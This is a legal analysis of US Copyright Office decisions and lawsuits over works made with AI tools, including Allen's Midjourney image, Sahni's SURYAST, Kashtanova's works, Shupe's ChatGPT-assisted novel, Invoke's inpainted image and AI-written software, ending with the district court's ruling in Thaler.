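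*Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* reports that Lee, when he asked to file his brief, said this was the first federal court to review the Office's test for someone who made a work by prompting AI. He concluded that the judge should reverse the refusal because it conflicts with the statute and Supreme Court precedent, and because copyright has always accommodated new ways of creating. Lee makes a similar argument in his article *Prompting Progress*, where he says the Office now requires authors to have sufficient control, avoid random elements, predict the final work and dictate specific results. He finds no support for these requirements in the Constitution, the Copyright Act or the Supreme Court's decisions.

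The Office says the phrase only restates what *Sarony* and *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* already require. An author must conceive and execute the expressive parts of a work, so supplying ideas and approving the result is not enough.

Lee's objection to a rule against randomness or surprise is sound, but the Office disclaims any such rule in its brief. The Office's requirement of control is harder to dismiss because the definition of an author in *Reid* supports it. Still, none of the Supreme Court cases establishes how much control is enough, and the phrase "traditional elements" does not define the amount either.

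Allen's constitutional argument is weaker. He says the refusal denies him "a constitutional right to own the Work". The Office answers that the copyright clause gives power to Congress and creates no rights by itself, and that Allen can own a copyright without registering it.

### How far the judge must defer

The Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron* required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, until the Court overruled it in *Loper Bright* in 2024. According to figures that Battat cites, agencies won 77.4 percent of the time when lower courts applied *Chevron* and 38.5 percent when they gave no deference. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so deference may not explain the whole gap.

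A judge may still give weight to an agency's view under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944) if the agency considered the question thoroughly, reasoned well and has been consistent. Allen says the Office's view on the meaning of "author" deserves no weight. Battat thinks the factors are mixed, partly because the Office's positions have shifted. But the Office has been fairly consistent on Midjourney prompts. It refused to treat them as authorship of the images in *Zarya of the Dawn* in February 2023, and it took the same view in its decision on Allen's picture and in its 2025 report.

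The Office says the Board only applied "a settled legal standard", so it wants the judge to use the ordinary test for agency decisions, which the Tenth Circuit calls "very deferential", especially on technical matters. It also cites several cases where courts deferred to the Register on what copyright covers, but all were decided before *Loper Bright*.

The dispute is also about whether the standard is settled. Courts had settled that a client who only describes what she wants is not an author, but no court had decided whether a prompt to an AI system is that kind of description.

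Battat uses a distinction from the legal scholars Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, who separated stating a rule, finding the facts and applying the rule to those facts. In Allen's case, the difficult step is applying the rule, because the judge must decide whether the facts about Midjourney and the prompts make Allen an author.

Battat would leave that mainly to judges, because otherwise two artists who worked in the same way could get opposite answers. This is persuasive, since the question will come up in thousands of applications and a ruling on one should help decide the next. But Battat also suggests that someone would need to hear Allen explain what he had in mind and decide whether to believe him. That could happen in an infringement trial, but it shouldn't happen here because the judge is reviewing a written record.

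### What each ruling would change

In his complaint, Allen asked the judge to order the Office to register the picture. The Office says the judge has no such power and cites *Atari Games Corp. v. Oman* (1992), in which the D.C. Circuit sent an application back to the Register for "renewed consideration". If the Office is right, the most Allen can win directly is another decision from the Office.

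The judge could uphold the refusal because Allen claimed more than he had authored and would not narrow his claim. This would be the easiest ruling to write, because the judge would not have to decide whether Allen authored any of the Midjourney image. It would confirm the Office's power to require a disclaimer, but other artists would learn little from it about prompting.

If the judge instead held that Allen's prompts could not make him the author, the Office would have its first court decision in favour of its position on prompts. That decision would not bind judges elsewhere, including the one hearing Sahni's case in California. It might not cover newer technology either, since the Office says in its brief that the case "does not concern" models from early 2025 onwards that can edit an image by following plain-English instructions. Allen could still apply to register his Photoshop edits.

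A win for Allen could be narrow too. The judge might find that the Board applied a blanket rule or explained its decision badly, and send the application back. IP & Media Law Updates points out that such a ruling might only require a more fact-specific inquiry, though even this could help artists who use AI deliberately as part of their process. The Office could then ask for the prompts again and might still refuse registration, with fuller reasons.

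The worst outcome for the Office would be a ruling that prompts like Allen's can amount to authorship. The Office would have to reconsider his application under that rule, and other applicants would cite the decision when they refused to disclaim their own images. Some applicants who received the 7,000 registrations with AI disclaimers might want to claim the material they had disclaimed. The Office would very likely appeal to the Tenth Circuit.

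Battat calls the case close but expects the judge to reverse the Office's refusal to register Allen's picture, mainly because the Office registered another AI-generated image, "A Single Piece of American Cheese", in January 2025. That reason is doubtful because the registration came more than a year after the Board's decision on Allen's picture, and Battat acknowledges that the image's owner seems to have disclaimed the AI-generated parts, which Allen would not do. Allen's refusal to disclaim them and the missing prompts make a win for the Office more likely.

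Losing might not end Allen's claim to be the author, because he could still sue an infringer. Battat says many people are using the picture without a license. In such a suit, Allen could submit his prompts as evidence and testify about how he used them. A ruling against him on the disclaimer alone would have little effect on that suit, but a ruling that he did not author the Midjourney image would make it much harder to pursue.

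## When an author's own material is fed into an AI system

Allen gave Midjourney only words, but other artists have an AI system transform their own drawing or photograph, so the result may contain some of their own work. The Office calls such material an "expressive input" and treats it more favourably than a prompt. It registered "Rose Enigma", which began as a pen drawing by the artist Kris Kashtanova, but refused "SURYAST", which began as a photograph by Ankit Sahni, who sued in May 2026.

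### The rule on perceptible human input

If someone puts her own copyrightable work into an AI system, the Office regards her as the author of whatever part of it is still "perceptible in the output". This rule comes from the 2025 report, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes in its commentary *Gen-AI output*, and it applies to text, images, audio and video. Her copyright covers the perceptible human expression, and perhaps the selection, coordination and arrangement of the human and AI-generated material together, but not the AI-generated elements on their own.

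When a novelist asks an AI system to tighten a chapter, many of her own sentences remain in the result. She wrote them before the system did anything, so she shouldn't have to show that she controlled it. A person also writes the prompt for an AI-generated picture, but nobody can read the prompt in the finished picture.

According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office was persuaded by a different reason, that an artist who starts from her own work can foresee a "limited range" of results, whereas someone who only writes prompts works from "an unknown starting point". This is in some tension with the Office's answer about Jackson Pollock, that control matters rather than predictability. The simpler reason, that the novelist had already written the sentences, seems stronger.

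The Office compares the resulting copyright to copyright in a derivative work, such as a translation or a film of a novel. A translator's copyright covers only what the translator added. With an expressive input, the human material comes first and the AI system adds to it, and the copyright is likewise limited to the human's part.

Foley & Lardner's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* (2025) explains that an artist's protection in the output overlaps with her existing copyright in the sketch, and that anyone who wants to use the output needs a license for the sketch. The rule therefore gives her little that she did not already own. Its main benefit is that she can register the picture she wants to publish.

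### Rose Enigma

Kashtanova applied to register "Rose Enigma" in March 2023, a few weeks after the Office excluded the Midjourney images from the registration of Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. The Center for Art Law (2023) reports that Kashtanova wanted to educate the Office about the different ways artists use AI.

This time Kashtanova gave Stable Diffusion, an image generator, a pen drawing and a text prompt asking for a young cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. Kashtanova wanted roses in particular, so she put "roses" in parentheses with a multiplier, which makes Stable Diffusion give a word more weight. Other terms, such as "photorealism" and "hyper-detailed", set the style. Kashtanova had worked as a photographer and added "cinematic lighting" to get harsh shadows. A separate tool let Kashtanova control the viewer's perspective.

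The result was a realistic, three-dimensional picture based on the drawing. As the Copyright Alliance recounts, the Office found several features of the drawing "clearly perceptible" in it:

- the outline of the mask;
- the position of the nose, mouth and cheekbones in relation to the mask;
- the arrangement of the stems and rosebuds;
- the shape and placement of the four leaves.

Kashtanova disclaimed the AI-generated elements, including the realistic modelling of the nose, lips and rosebuds and the light and shadow in the background. The Office then registered the work. The registration therefore covers the layout of the face and flowers but not their realistic appearance. A competitor could copy the lighting, but would risk infringement by copying the layout.

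Kashtanova's lawyers had made a broader argument, relying on the prompt as well as the drawing. Morrison Foerster's *Artist Seeks Copyright of AI Artwork That Uses Own Drawing* describes a letter in which they called Stable Diffusion an "assisting instrument" that Kashtanova had used to realise an original mental conception. But the prompt specified photorealism and dramatic lighting, and the disclaimer excludes the realistic modelling and the background lighting. The registration therefore seems to rest on the drawing, and it offers little support to artists who supply only prompts.

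### How Sahni made SURYAST

Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and put the photograph into an app called RAGHAV as the "base image", with van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the "style image". He chose a number that set how strongly the app would apply the style. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023), the Review Board's decision, notes that he did not disclose the number and did not claim to have changed the picture afterwards.

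RAGHAV works by neural style transfer. Its developer first trained a neural network to recognise images using ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images, then trained it on "content and style images" to transfer the look of one picture to the contents of another. When a user supplies two new images, the app generates an image with the content of the first and the style of the second.

In his application of December 1, 2021, Sahni listed himself as the author of "photograph, 2-D artwork" and RAGHAV as the author of "2-D artwork". When the examiner asked how he had used the app, Sahni replied with a 17-page description in which he called the app's contribution "distinct, disparate and independent" from his own. In June 2022 the Office refused the application because it could not separate the human authorship from what the app had produced.

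Sahni asked the Office to reconsider and to remove RAGHAV as an author. In April 2023 the Office refused again, this time because SURYAST was a derivative work without enough new human authorship. Sahni told Managing IP that he was surprised to see it called a derivative work. He said that an author makes many intermediate versions and that it is fallacious to treat each as a derivative of the one before. He later told the Board that he had taken the photograph to make SURYAST, much as a painter makes a sketch, so the Board should consider everything he had contributed at both stages.

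### The Board's reasons

The Board rejected this on December 11, 2023. Sahni had fixed the photograph separately, so it was a separate work with its own copyright. For a derivative work, the U.S. Copyright Office considers only "the new authorship that the author contributed", so the Board set the photograph aside and asked who had authored the rest.

The Board found that the RAGHAV app had determined how to combine the two images. Sahni had supplied only the photograph, the painting and the number. In the Board's view, how RAGHAV interpreted the photograph depended on how the model worked and which images its developer had used to train it, not on specific instructions from Sahni.

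His choices also did not amount to authorship. By choosing the two images, he contributed only the idea of "an altered version of his photograph in the style of The Starry Night". The number he chose was too trivial to count under *Feist*.

Internet & Technology Law raises the question of whether Sahni would have done better by using his own painting style. He probably would not have, because the Office regards style itself as unprotectable. He would need to show that particular expression from his painting was perceptible in the output, but style transfer takes the content from the other picture.

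The Board's reasoning was convincing about the brush strokes and colours, which Sahni had not chosen individually, but less convincing about the composition. The Board wrote that Sahni did not control where the sunset, clouds and building would go, or even "whether they would appear in the output". Yet it had just said that they appeared because the app generates an image with the same content as the base image. If so, the building's position in SURYAST presumably depends a good deal on where Sahni stood when he took the photograph.

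Sahni also damaged his own case by arguing that SURYAST was not a derivative work because it was not "substantially similar" to the photograph. The less SURYAST resembles the photograph, the less of his photographic expression it can contain.

### Whether the two outcomes are consistent

Kashtanova and Sahni each made a picture and had an AI system turn it into another that kept recognisable parts of the original. It is not obvious why Kashtanova's pen drawing can support a registration but Sahni's photograph can't.

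Different elements of the originals survived in the two works. A pen drawing consists of lines and shapes, and the Office could still see these in "Rose Enigma". Much of a photograph's expression can be in its light, colour and texture, which RAGHAV largely replaced. Sahni could point mainly to a sunset, clouds, the contours of a building and a sky that fills the upper two thirds of the picture. He has no claim to sunsets or clouds as such, but courts do protect a photographer's choices about composition. The difference might justify a narrower registration than Kashtanova's, but it doesn't seem enough to justify refusing registration altogether, because *Feist* requires so little creativity.

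The applicants' claims also differed. Kashtanova disclaimed the AI-generated elements, but Sahni argued that he was the author of the whole picture. Claiming the whole work was part of the reason the Board refused Allen's application three months earlier, but not Sahni's. The Board mentioned the disclaimer rule in general terms without suggesting that a disclaimer would have helped Sahni, and its account of the correspondence includes no offer like the one Allen declined. It invited Sahni to register the photograph on its own. His first application had at least listed RAGHAV as an author of the artwork alongside himself.

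Sahni argued that the photograph's expressive elements could support registration of SURYAST because they also appeared in it. The Board rejected this reasoning, but the Office later adopted it. Under the 2025 report, such elements can support a registration if people can still perceive them.

The application for "Rose Enigma" would probably have failed under the Board's method. The examiner would have disregarded the drawing because Kashtanova had fixed it separately. The new material was the realistic surfaces and the lighting, for which Kashtanova had written only prompts.

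The Board's method is also hard to reconcile with the application form. An author normally has to exclude her own earlier work only if she has published or registered it. The Board did not say that Sahni had done either, and by inviting him to register the photograph, it implied that he had not yet done so.

The Office most likely changed its approach. The Center for Art Law described the "Rose Enigma" application as pending on December 8, 2023, three days before the Board ruled on SURYAST, so the Office had not yet had to explain both results. It could still defend them by pointing to the different claims, but that would imply that Sahni can now register the perceptible parts of his photograph in SURYAST if he disclaims the rest. Following the "Rose Enigma" disclaimer, he might exclude the brush strokes, colours and textures.

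In practice, he would gain little over registering the photograph alone. Either way, he could object if someone copied his composition from SURYAST, but not if they borrowed only its colours and swirling sky.

### Filters and generators

After the April 2023 refusal, Sahni's lawyer, Alex Garens, told Managing IP that under the Office's reasoning, using an AI-powered tool or filter "would likely render the output unprotectable". He was worried about the effect beyond Sahni's picture, because people who make videos, films and music use such tools widely.

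This fear was reasonable at the time. Suppose a studio runs footage it shot through an AI filter that makes every scene look like an oil painting. Under the Board's method, the studio might have to register the unfiltered footage, which no audience will see. Under the 2025 report, it could disclaim the painted effect and register the version it releases, because the performances and camera work would still be perceptible. The later rule therefore removes most of the danger Garens described, though it would not give Sahni the copyright he wants in the Van Gogh effect.

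Ballard Spahr (2023), another law firm, reads the SURYAST decision as distinguishing photo-editing software from photo-generating software. Sahni had compared RAGHAV to Photoshop, which might apply red and blue shades to a photograph on a user's command. The Board answered that RAGHAV generates a new image from features it has learned, rather than laying one image over another like a filter. Sahni had said much the same in his first description. In a footnote, the Board also quoted him saying elsewhere that "Raghav chooses and creates the brush strokes and colour palette".

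The distinction is useful for extreme cases but is not a clear test. An ordinary digital filter also computes new pixel values, and someone who clicks a sepia preset does not choose each shade of brown. The difference is how much of the result the software determines beyond the user's command. RAGHAV determines far more than a sepia filter does, but other AI tools fall between them.

The Board said it would have refused the application even if RAGHAV were a filter, because choosing a filter's strength is not creative enough. That is a good reason to deny Sahni a copyright in the filter's effect, but not to ignore the underlying photograph. A photographer who adds a sepia tint to an unpublished picture is still the picture's author, and her composition is still visible.

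The Randy Travis recording, which the Office registered, is another awkward comparison, because it was built on James Dupré's performance much as SURYAST was built on Sahni's photograph. The Office could plausibly say that more of Dupré's expression survived than of Sahni's. But then the result depends on how much human expression remains, and it matters less whether the software edits or generates.

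This also makes the strength setting more important than the Board acknowledged, because a low setting should leave more of the photograph intact than a high one, even if choosing the number takes no creativity. An artist who wants to rely on the 2025 rule would be wise to keep the original picture and a record of her settings.

### Sahni's lawsuit

Sahni's company, Suryast U.S. Enterprises LLC, sued Perlmutter in the federal court for the Central District of California on May 8, 2026. Moreno (2026) reported the suit three days later in *Copyright Office Sued Over Rejection Of AI 'Starry Night' Art*. According to IP & Media Law Updates, the company sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, accusing the Office of applying a blanket rule without considering the facts.

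PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026) quotes the complaint on how Sahni made the picture. The company argues that the photograph "established the baseline creative elements of the work", including the buildings, the sunset, the large area of sky and their relative positions. It says Sahni chose Van Gogh's palette, broad brush strokes and curved lines, then used RAGHAV to add them while keeping the baseline elements.

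The first passage is more promising because it relies on something Sahni made himself, which fits the 2025 rule. But it conflicts with his earlier argument that SURYAST was not substantially similar to the photograph. The second passage describes a style, which Sahni neither invented nor applied stroke by stroke.

The claim that the Office applied a blanket rule looks weak, because the Board examined how RAGHAV works and what Sahni did with it. His company has a better argument against the Board's explanation of the composition, which looks contradictory. The Board accepted that the app preserves the photograph's content but denied that Sahni had any control over where that content appeared. The company could also ask why Kashtanova's drawing counted and Sahni's photograph didn't, although the Office can reply that the judge should assess the 2023 decision on the record the Board had then.

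The judge in Sahni's case, unlike Allen's, has to follow the Ninth Circuit's decision in *S.O.S., Inc. v. Payday, Inc.* That decision is less of an obstacle for Sahni because he supplied a picture instead of only describing what he wanted, much as Andrien supplied maps to his printer. But Andrien's printer did not change the substance of what he had expressed, whereas RAGHAV changed the colours and texture of nearly everything in Sahni's photograph.

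Sahni's own statements may also cause him trouble. CIPPIC, a Canadian public interest law clinic, has asked Canada's Federal Court to remove or correct a registration that names him and the RAGHAV app as co-authors of SURYAST. Canada's copyright office issued the registration through an automated system that does not check authorship. In that case, Sahni argues that the app is a genuine co-author that interpreted his inputs independently, but he told the US Review Board that it applied the style "mechanically". The Canadian papers are not in the Board's record, but his 2022 description of the app's contribution as "independent" is.

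The press reports from May appeared before the Office's answer was due, and no ruling has been widely reported since. As in Allen's case, a win might get Sahni only a new decision from the Office. The Office could then apply its 2025 rule and offer to register what remains of the photograph if he disclaims the Van Gogh effect.

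## Editing, selecting and arranging AI output

Sahni and Kashtanova each gave an AI system a picture of their own to transform. Many people instead do their creative work after the AI has generated something, by retouching a picture, rewriting a paragraph or putting many outputs in order. The Office recognises authorship in both creative changes to an output and the creative selection, coordination and arrangement of outputs. The applicant must still exclude the AI-generated material from the claim.

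### Two ways to add authorship after generation

According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a person can change AI-generated material so much "that the modifications meet the standard for copyright protection". The copyright then covers only those changes. If an artist paints a stormy sky over a generated one, for example, her copyright covers only the new sky. The Office compares an edited output to a derivative work. It isn't strictly one, because a derivative work must build on an earlier "work", and in the Office's view a picture made entirely by AI doesn't qualify.

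A person can claim copyright in an arrangement without changing the material arranged. The editor of a poetry anthology can own a copyright in the choice and order of poems she didn't write, and the Copyright Act calls the result a compilation. The elements don't need copyright of their own. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Registration of Claims to Copyright* (2012), a policy statement, already dealt with claims in the arrangement of exercises and other unprotected material. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned in a similar way about the book attributed to celestial beings. The Office's position here is better supported than its position on prompts because it could apply an old rule almost unchanged.

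The Office generally refuses to register a compilation of only two or three elements, because choosing so few takes too little creativity.

### A comic book with generated pictures

*Zarya of the Dawn* has 18 pages, according to a summary on JD Supra. Kashtanova wrote the text, generated the pictures with Midjourney, and then cropped them and arranged them into panels. The application didn't mention AI, and the Office registered the whole book on September 15, 2022. On October 28, the Office warned Kashtanova that it might cancel the registration and asked for evidence of "substantial human involvement", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Pilot Public Records System Mistakenly Reflects Cancellation of Registration* (2023).

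In reply, Kashtanova's lawyer, Van Lindberg, defended the entire registration. He described how Kashtanova had taken pictures through hundreds and sometimes thousands of versions, and argued that the prompts were themselves creative and that Kashtanova had personally edited some of the pictures.

The Office decided on February 21, 2023, that Kashtanova was the author of the text and the arrangement but not of the pictures. Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright?* quotes the Office's finding that she had "selected, refined, cropped, positioned, framed, and arranged" the images. An arrangement claim is easy to support here because a comic book artist has to decide which picture goes with which words on every page.

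On the pictures, the Office reasoned that users don't control Midjourney because they can't predict what it will create. Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images* objected that people can predict many things they don't control, and can control things they can't predict, as Jackson Pollock did with his paint. By 2025 the Office largely agreed, but this would not have helped Kashtanova because the Office's conclusion about prompts had not changed.

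Kashtanova also got no credit for Photoshop edits to two pictures. The Office found the changes to one too slight. It made no decision on the other because, without the unedited picture, it couldn't tell what Kashtanova had added. It also made no decision on Allen's Photoshop edits. An artist who wants credit for retouching therefore has reason to keep the unedited output.

The Office then replaced Kashtanova's registration. According to Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Zarya of the Dawn”*, the new registration covers the "text" and the selection, coordination and arrangement of that text and "artwork generated by artificial intelligence". It excludes the artwork on its own. It kept the old effective date, according to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026).

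### A novel written with ChatGPT

Kashtanova had written every word of *Zarya*, but Elisa Shupe, a US Army veteran, asked the Office to register a novel whose text came largely from ChatGPT. Shupe based the book, *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words*, on her own life and published it on Amazon under a pen name, as *Wired* reported in *Author Granted Copyright Over Book With AI-Generated Text With a Twist* (2024).

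Shupe applied on October 10, 2023, and claimed everything, including the AI-generated text. She asked for an exemption under the Americans with Disabilities Act because cognitive impairments make it hard for her to write. The Office refused a week later. In January 2024, a legal clinic at Brooklyn Law School asked the Office to reconsider. The clinic compared ChatGPT to an amputee's prosthetic leg and said the Office had discriminated against Shupe. It also argued that she had at least selected and organised the pieces of generated text.

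The clinic supplied a long log of Shupe's prompts, custom commands and edits, with the raw output beside the finished book. She had altered nearly every line. For example, she changed ChatGPT's description of a character called Mark from "a complex mix of concern and annoyance evident in his gaze" to "his gaze reflecting both worry and irritation".

In April 2024 the Office registered the book, but only for Shupe's "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of sentences that ChatGPT had produced. It didn't respond to the disability argument. The prosthetic comparison is sympathetic but fits copyright law poorly, because ChatGPT wrote the sentences, whereas the AI model in Randy Travis's recording converted a person's existing performance. Press accounts describe the registration as backdated to October 10, but an applicant who overturns a refusal normally keeps the original filing date.

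Hogan Lovells' *Windows into the future* describes the decision as extending the *Zarya* approach from pictures to text. The decision also goes further than *Zarya* because Kashtanova combined human-written text with the generated pictures, while Shupe, according to the certificate, arranged only generated material.

Why the certificate doesn't mention her edits is less clear. The Office told applicants in 2023 that an author may claim "revisions and modifications to AI generated text", and Shupe had revised almost the whole book. The Office doesn't comment on individual registrations, but it may have thought that swapping "concern" for "worry" adds too little, or the clinic may never have claimed the edits separately. A single change like those to the sentence about Mark is weak evidence of authorship, but a few thousand together might well be enough. If so, Shupe has a copyright in her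 revisions that the certificate doesn't record.

### What someone may copy from Shupe's book

Under *Feist*, copyright protects an arrangement of facts only if the arrangement is original. Rural Telephone had published a directory, and Feist copied more than a thousand of its listings into a rival one. Feist won because copyright does not protect facts such as telephone numbers, and listing subscribers alphabetically was not original. The Supreme Court added that even an original arrangement of facts gets only "thin" protection, so a competitor can take the facts and arrange them differently.

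If the Office is right about AI-generated text, Shupe's sentences have roughly the same status as those listings, though her arrangement is original. The table applies that reasoning to her book and does not cover any copyright she may have in her revisions.

| What the copyist does | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the complete book under another title | Infringes | Takes the whole selection and order |
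| Uses a few sentences in another novel | Does not infringe | The claim does not cover the sentences |
| Takes many passages and rearranges them into a different story | Probably does not infringe | Takes the material but not the order |
| Reprints one long chapter unchanged | Uncertain | The chapter contains part of her arrangement |
| Keeps the order but has software reword every sentence | Uncertain, and difficult for Shupe | The order survives, but none of the text she arranged does |

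Matthew Sag, a law professor, told *Wired* that Shupe has "thin copyright", like the editor of an anthology of other people's poems. Erica Van Loon, an intellectual property lawyer, said it was hard to imagine anything narrower.

They are right about the law, but the registration may be worth more to Shupe than this suggests. Someone who pirates a self-published novel will usually sell the whole file, and she can sue over that. Sofia Vescovo, the student who worked on the appeal, said the team wanted to protect Shupe against this kind of copying.

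A thin copyright is worth much less if the parts are valuable separately. A merchandiser could put a single picture from *Zarya* on a T-shirt without copying Kashtanova's arrangement. A film studio would have a similar problem with AI-generated special effects. The Office says they don't prevent copyright in the film as a whole, but *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI-generated works?* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) points out that anyone would be free to copy the effects footage.

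### A picture made of generated parts

"A Single Piece of American Cheese" is one continuous image, without the pages or paragraphs that someone can visibly put in order in a comic book or novel. An AI system generated every part of it. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of Invoke, made it on his company's image platform to find out how little human work the Office would accept. Invoke also hoped to attract customers, since artists are more likely to pay for a tool if they can register what they make with it.

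*Cheese and AI* (2025), a post by copyright scholar William Patry on the Patry Copyright Blog, describes Keirsey's process. Keirsey began with a prompt for faces in fractured glass, glazed brushstrokes and spaghetti hair. He chose one of the three images the model generated, placed it on a digital canvas and enlarged it. He then used "inpainting", which means marking part of a picture so that the system regenerates only that part, following a prompt and other settings. He did this more than 35 times in ten minutes, refining some features and adding others, including a third eye, melting cheese, an upper body and internal organs.

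Invoke applied in August 2024, and the Office refused because it found no human authorship. Invoke then sent a time-lapse video of Keirsey at work and compared the picture to a collage. The Office registered the claim on January 30, 2025, the day after it published the 2025 report. It found "sufficient" human authorship in "the selection, arrangement, and coordination of the AI-generated material", according to its letter, quoted in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (Winshel, 2025).

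Invoke (2025) says it claimed only the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, not the individual parts. The company is the legal author because Keirsey made the picture as its employee.

Patry and Winshel both thought the finished picture differed little from the image Keirsey had started with. If they are right, the bar for registration is low, and the registration Invoke obtained is worth little. Under the Office's reasoning, nobody owns the starting image. Patry printed it beside the final version, so a competitor who wants a similar picture can use the starting image, which lacks the cheese.

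Keirsey's work counted where Allen's did not because Keirsey's decisions accumulated in the picture. Allen made hundreds of attempts but ended up with one generated image, and the Office gives no credit for choosing a single output. Keirsey's third eye stayed where he had put it while he worked on the cheese. The finished picture contained dozens of his decisions about placement, far more than the two or three elements that the Office considers too few.

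He could also prove it, because Invoke's software stores each region the user accepts as a separate layer and records the settings, so the examiner could follow the picture's development. Allen had declined to show the Office his prompts. Patry thought Invoke's records changed the Office's mind, and the sequence of events supports him, since the picture was the same in August and January.

### Whether this fits the rule on prompts

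The Office can reconcile the registration with its rule on prompts. Keirsey's prompts did not make him the author of the cheese, the eye or the organs, and Invoke claimed none of them. But he did decide that a face should have a third eye and cheese on top, and he can be the author of that arrangement, just as an anthology editor gets a copyright in her arrangement without becoming the author of any poem. This reasoning also fits the 2025 report's favourable view of tools that regenerate part of an image.

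*AI-generated image received copyright registration* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, takes the opposite view. It calls the Office's distinction false because inpainting also uses prompts, and argues that the Office should ask only whether someone made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means. Someone who types "put melting cheese on her head and a third eye above her nose" has made the same decisions about placement as Keirsey, yet would get no copyright protection under the Office's general rule.

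A reasonable answer is that the software enforces the boundary of a marked region, while it may ignore a position typed in a prompt, as Gemini ignored the request for detailed wood in the Office's cat picture. Keirsey knew where the cheese would be, even though he could not be sure what it would look like. This difference shrinks as systems get better at following written instructions, so the Office may eventually have to accept that users can arrange elements through some prompts too.

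The comparison with a collage is also imperfect. A collage artist cuts out existing pictures and decides how they fit together, while an inpainting model generates each new part to match its surroundings and so does some of the coordinating. Keirsey still chose what to add, where to add it and which version to keep. Those choices support a claim to selection and arrangement, but crediting him with the coordination as well seems generous.

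Keirsey could get protection for placing the cheese on the head but not for the cheese, just as someone who makes a collage of other people's photographs can claim the arrangement but not the photographs. A reader of the blog found this absurd, but made the better point that Keirsey could also have claimed the cheese if he had painted, drawn or photographed it.

Ladhani reads the case differently again. She distinguishes editing by hand from telling the system what to change, and describes Keirsey as having edited manually. But by Invoke's own account, Keirsey marked the regions himself and the system generated what went into them, which is much closer to telling the system what to change. On those facts, her test points towards a refusal, which suggests that the Office accepted less human work than she assumes.

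On balance, the first reading describes the law better, since Invoke disclaimed everything that Keirsey had only prompted. But the registration makes the rule on prompts less important in practice. If the Office refuses to register an image that an artist spent weeks prompting, she could rearrange it in an inpainting tool for ten minutes and perhaps register the result. The registration would cover only her rearrangement, not the original image.

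ChatGPT Is Eating the World cites the registration as a sign that the Office has become more receptive to AI works. It also points out that the phrase "traditional elements of authorship" appears four times in the 2023 guidance but only once in the 2025 report, in a quotation. The change in wording now looks like doubtful evidence, because the Office defended the phrase in Allen's case a year later. Stronger evidence is that the 2025 report gave examples of how someone could select and arrange material with an AI tool, which the 2023 guidance had hardly explained.

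### Software written mostly by AI

Copyright protects computer programs as literary works, so the same rules apply to code. They have become more important with "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and an AI system writes it. This closely resembles *S.O.S., Inc. v. Payday, Inc.*, where the client who described her software to programmers was not its author. A vibe coder who only describes features and accepts the results would probably not be an author either, though here there is no human programmer who could be the author instead.

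Suppose a company's billing program has forty modules. Engineers wrote four, an AI system wrote the other thirty-six, and the engineers decided how they all fit together. The company has an ordinary copyright in the four modules its engineers wrote. If the Office is right, it has none in the generated modules, except where an engineer rewrote one creatively. Fixing a bug may not be enough, because there is often only one sensible way to fix it.

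The remaining claim is to the arrangement of the modules, and it is weaker than the one in *Zarya*. Kashtanova arranged pictures to tell a story, whereas engineers mostly arrange code so that it runs well. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any "system" or "method of operation" from protection. Google explains in its guidance on open source projects that whoever publishes a collective work holds only a thin copyright in the selection and arrangement, while each contributor owns her own part. In the billing program, most of the parts would have no owner.

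A competitor who obtained the code could therefore copy a generated module but not the whole program. This would hurt the company more than a copied paragraph would hurt Shupe, because a good module is useful by itself. Open source developers have a related problem, because their licences set conditions on copying that are hard to enforce through copyright if nobody owns the code.

By July 2026, companies had begun to adapt by documenting what their engineers contributed, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*.

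The records will help only if they show what people wrote or changed. A log of instructions and approvals is mostly evidence that an engineer prompted the system. A company would do better to save the generated code before anyone edits it, then record each human change separately, much as Invoke's software stored Keirsey's layers. Keeping engineers on the most valuable projects also makes sense, provided they write or substantially rewrite some of the code.

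Trade secret law doesn't require a human author. It protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It suits software that runs on a company's own servers, where customers never see the code. A company can also combine copyright and trade secret protection, because the Office lets applicants black out trade secrets in the source code they deposit.

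But trade secret law does not protect against a competitor who works out the same thing independently or by studying a product it bought lawfully. AI makes this weakness worse because a rival can describe the same feature to its own system and may get a module that works just as well.

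## What the courts decided in Thaler and what the Supreme Court's denial confirmed

The Office worked out its rules for comic books, novels and edited pictures almost entirely on its own. Of the refusals described so far, only Thaler's has gone all the way through the courts. The judges had an easier question than whether Shupe or Allen was an author, because Thaler had told the Office that no human made his picture.

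### The district court's ruling

Judge Beryl Howell, of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the Office on August 18, 2023. She saw only one legal question, whether copyright protects a work "generated autonomously by a computer", and answered no. She called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright".

Howell began with dictionary definitions of "author" and concluded that a work needs an originator capable of intellectual, creative or artistic labor. A good enough machine might meet that description, so she turned to history to explain why the originator must be human. The founders saw copyright as a way to encourage people to create, and a machine needs no encouragement. The Copyright Act of 1909 allowed a "person" to secure copyright, and in 1976 Congress intended to keep the existing standard of originality. Howell also read the Supreme Court's decisions,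 from *Burrow-Giles* onwards, as resting on acts of human creativity.

Judge Howell concluded that the 1909 Act was unambiguously limited to human creators because it let a "person" secure copyright. That doesn't follow, because a company is also a person in law. But this objection doesn't help Thaler much, since his machine was neither a human being nor a company.

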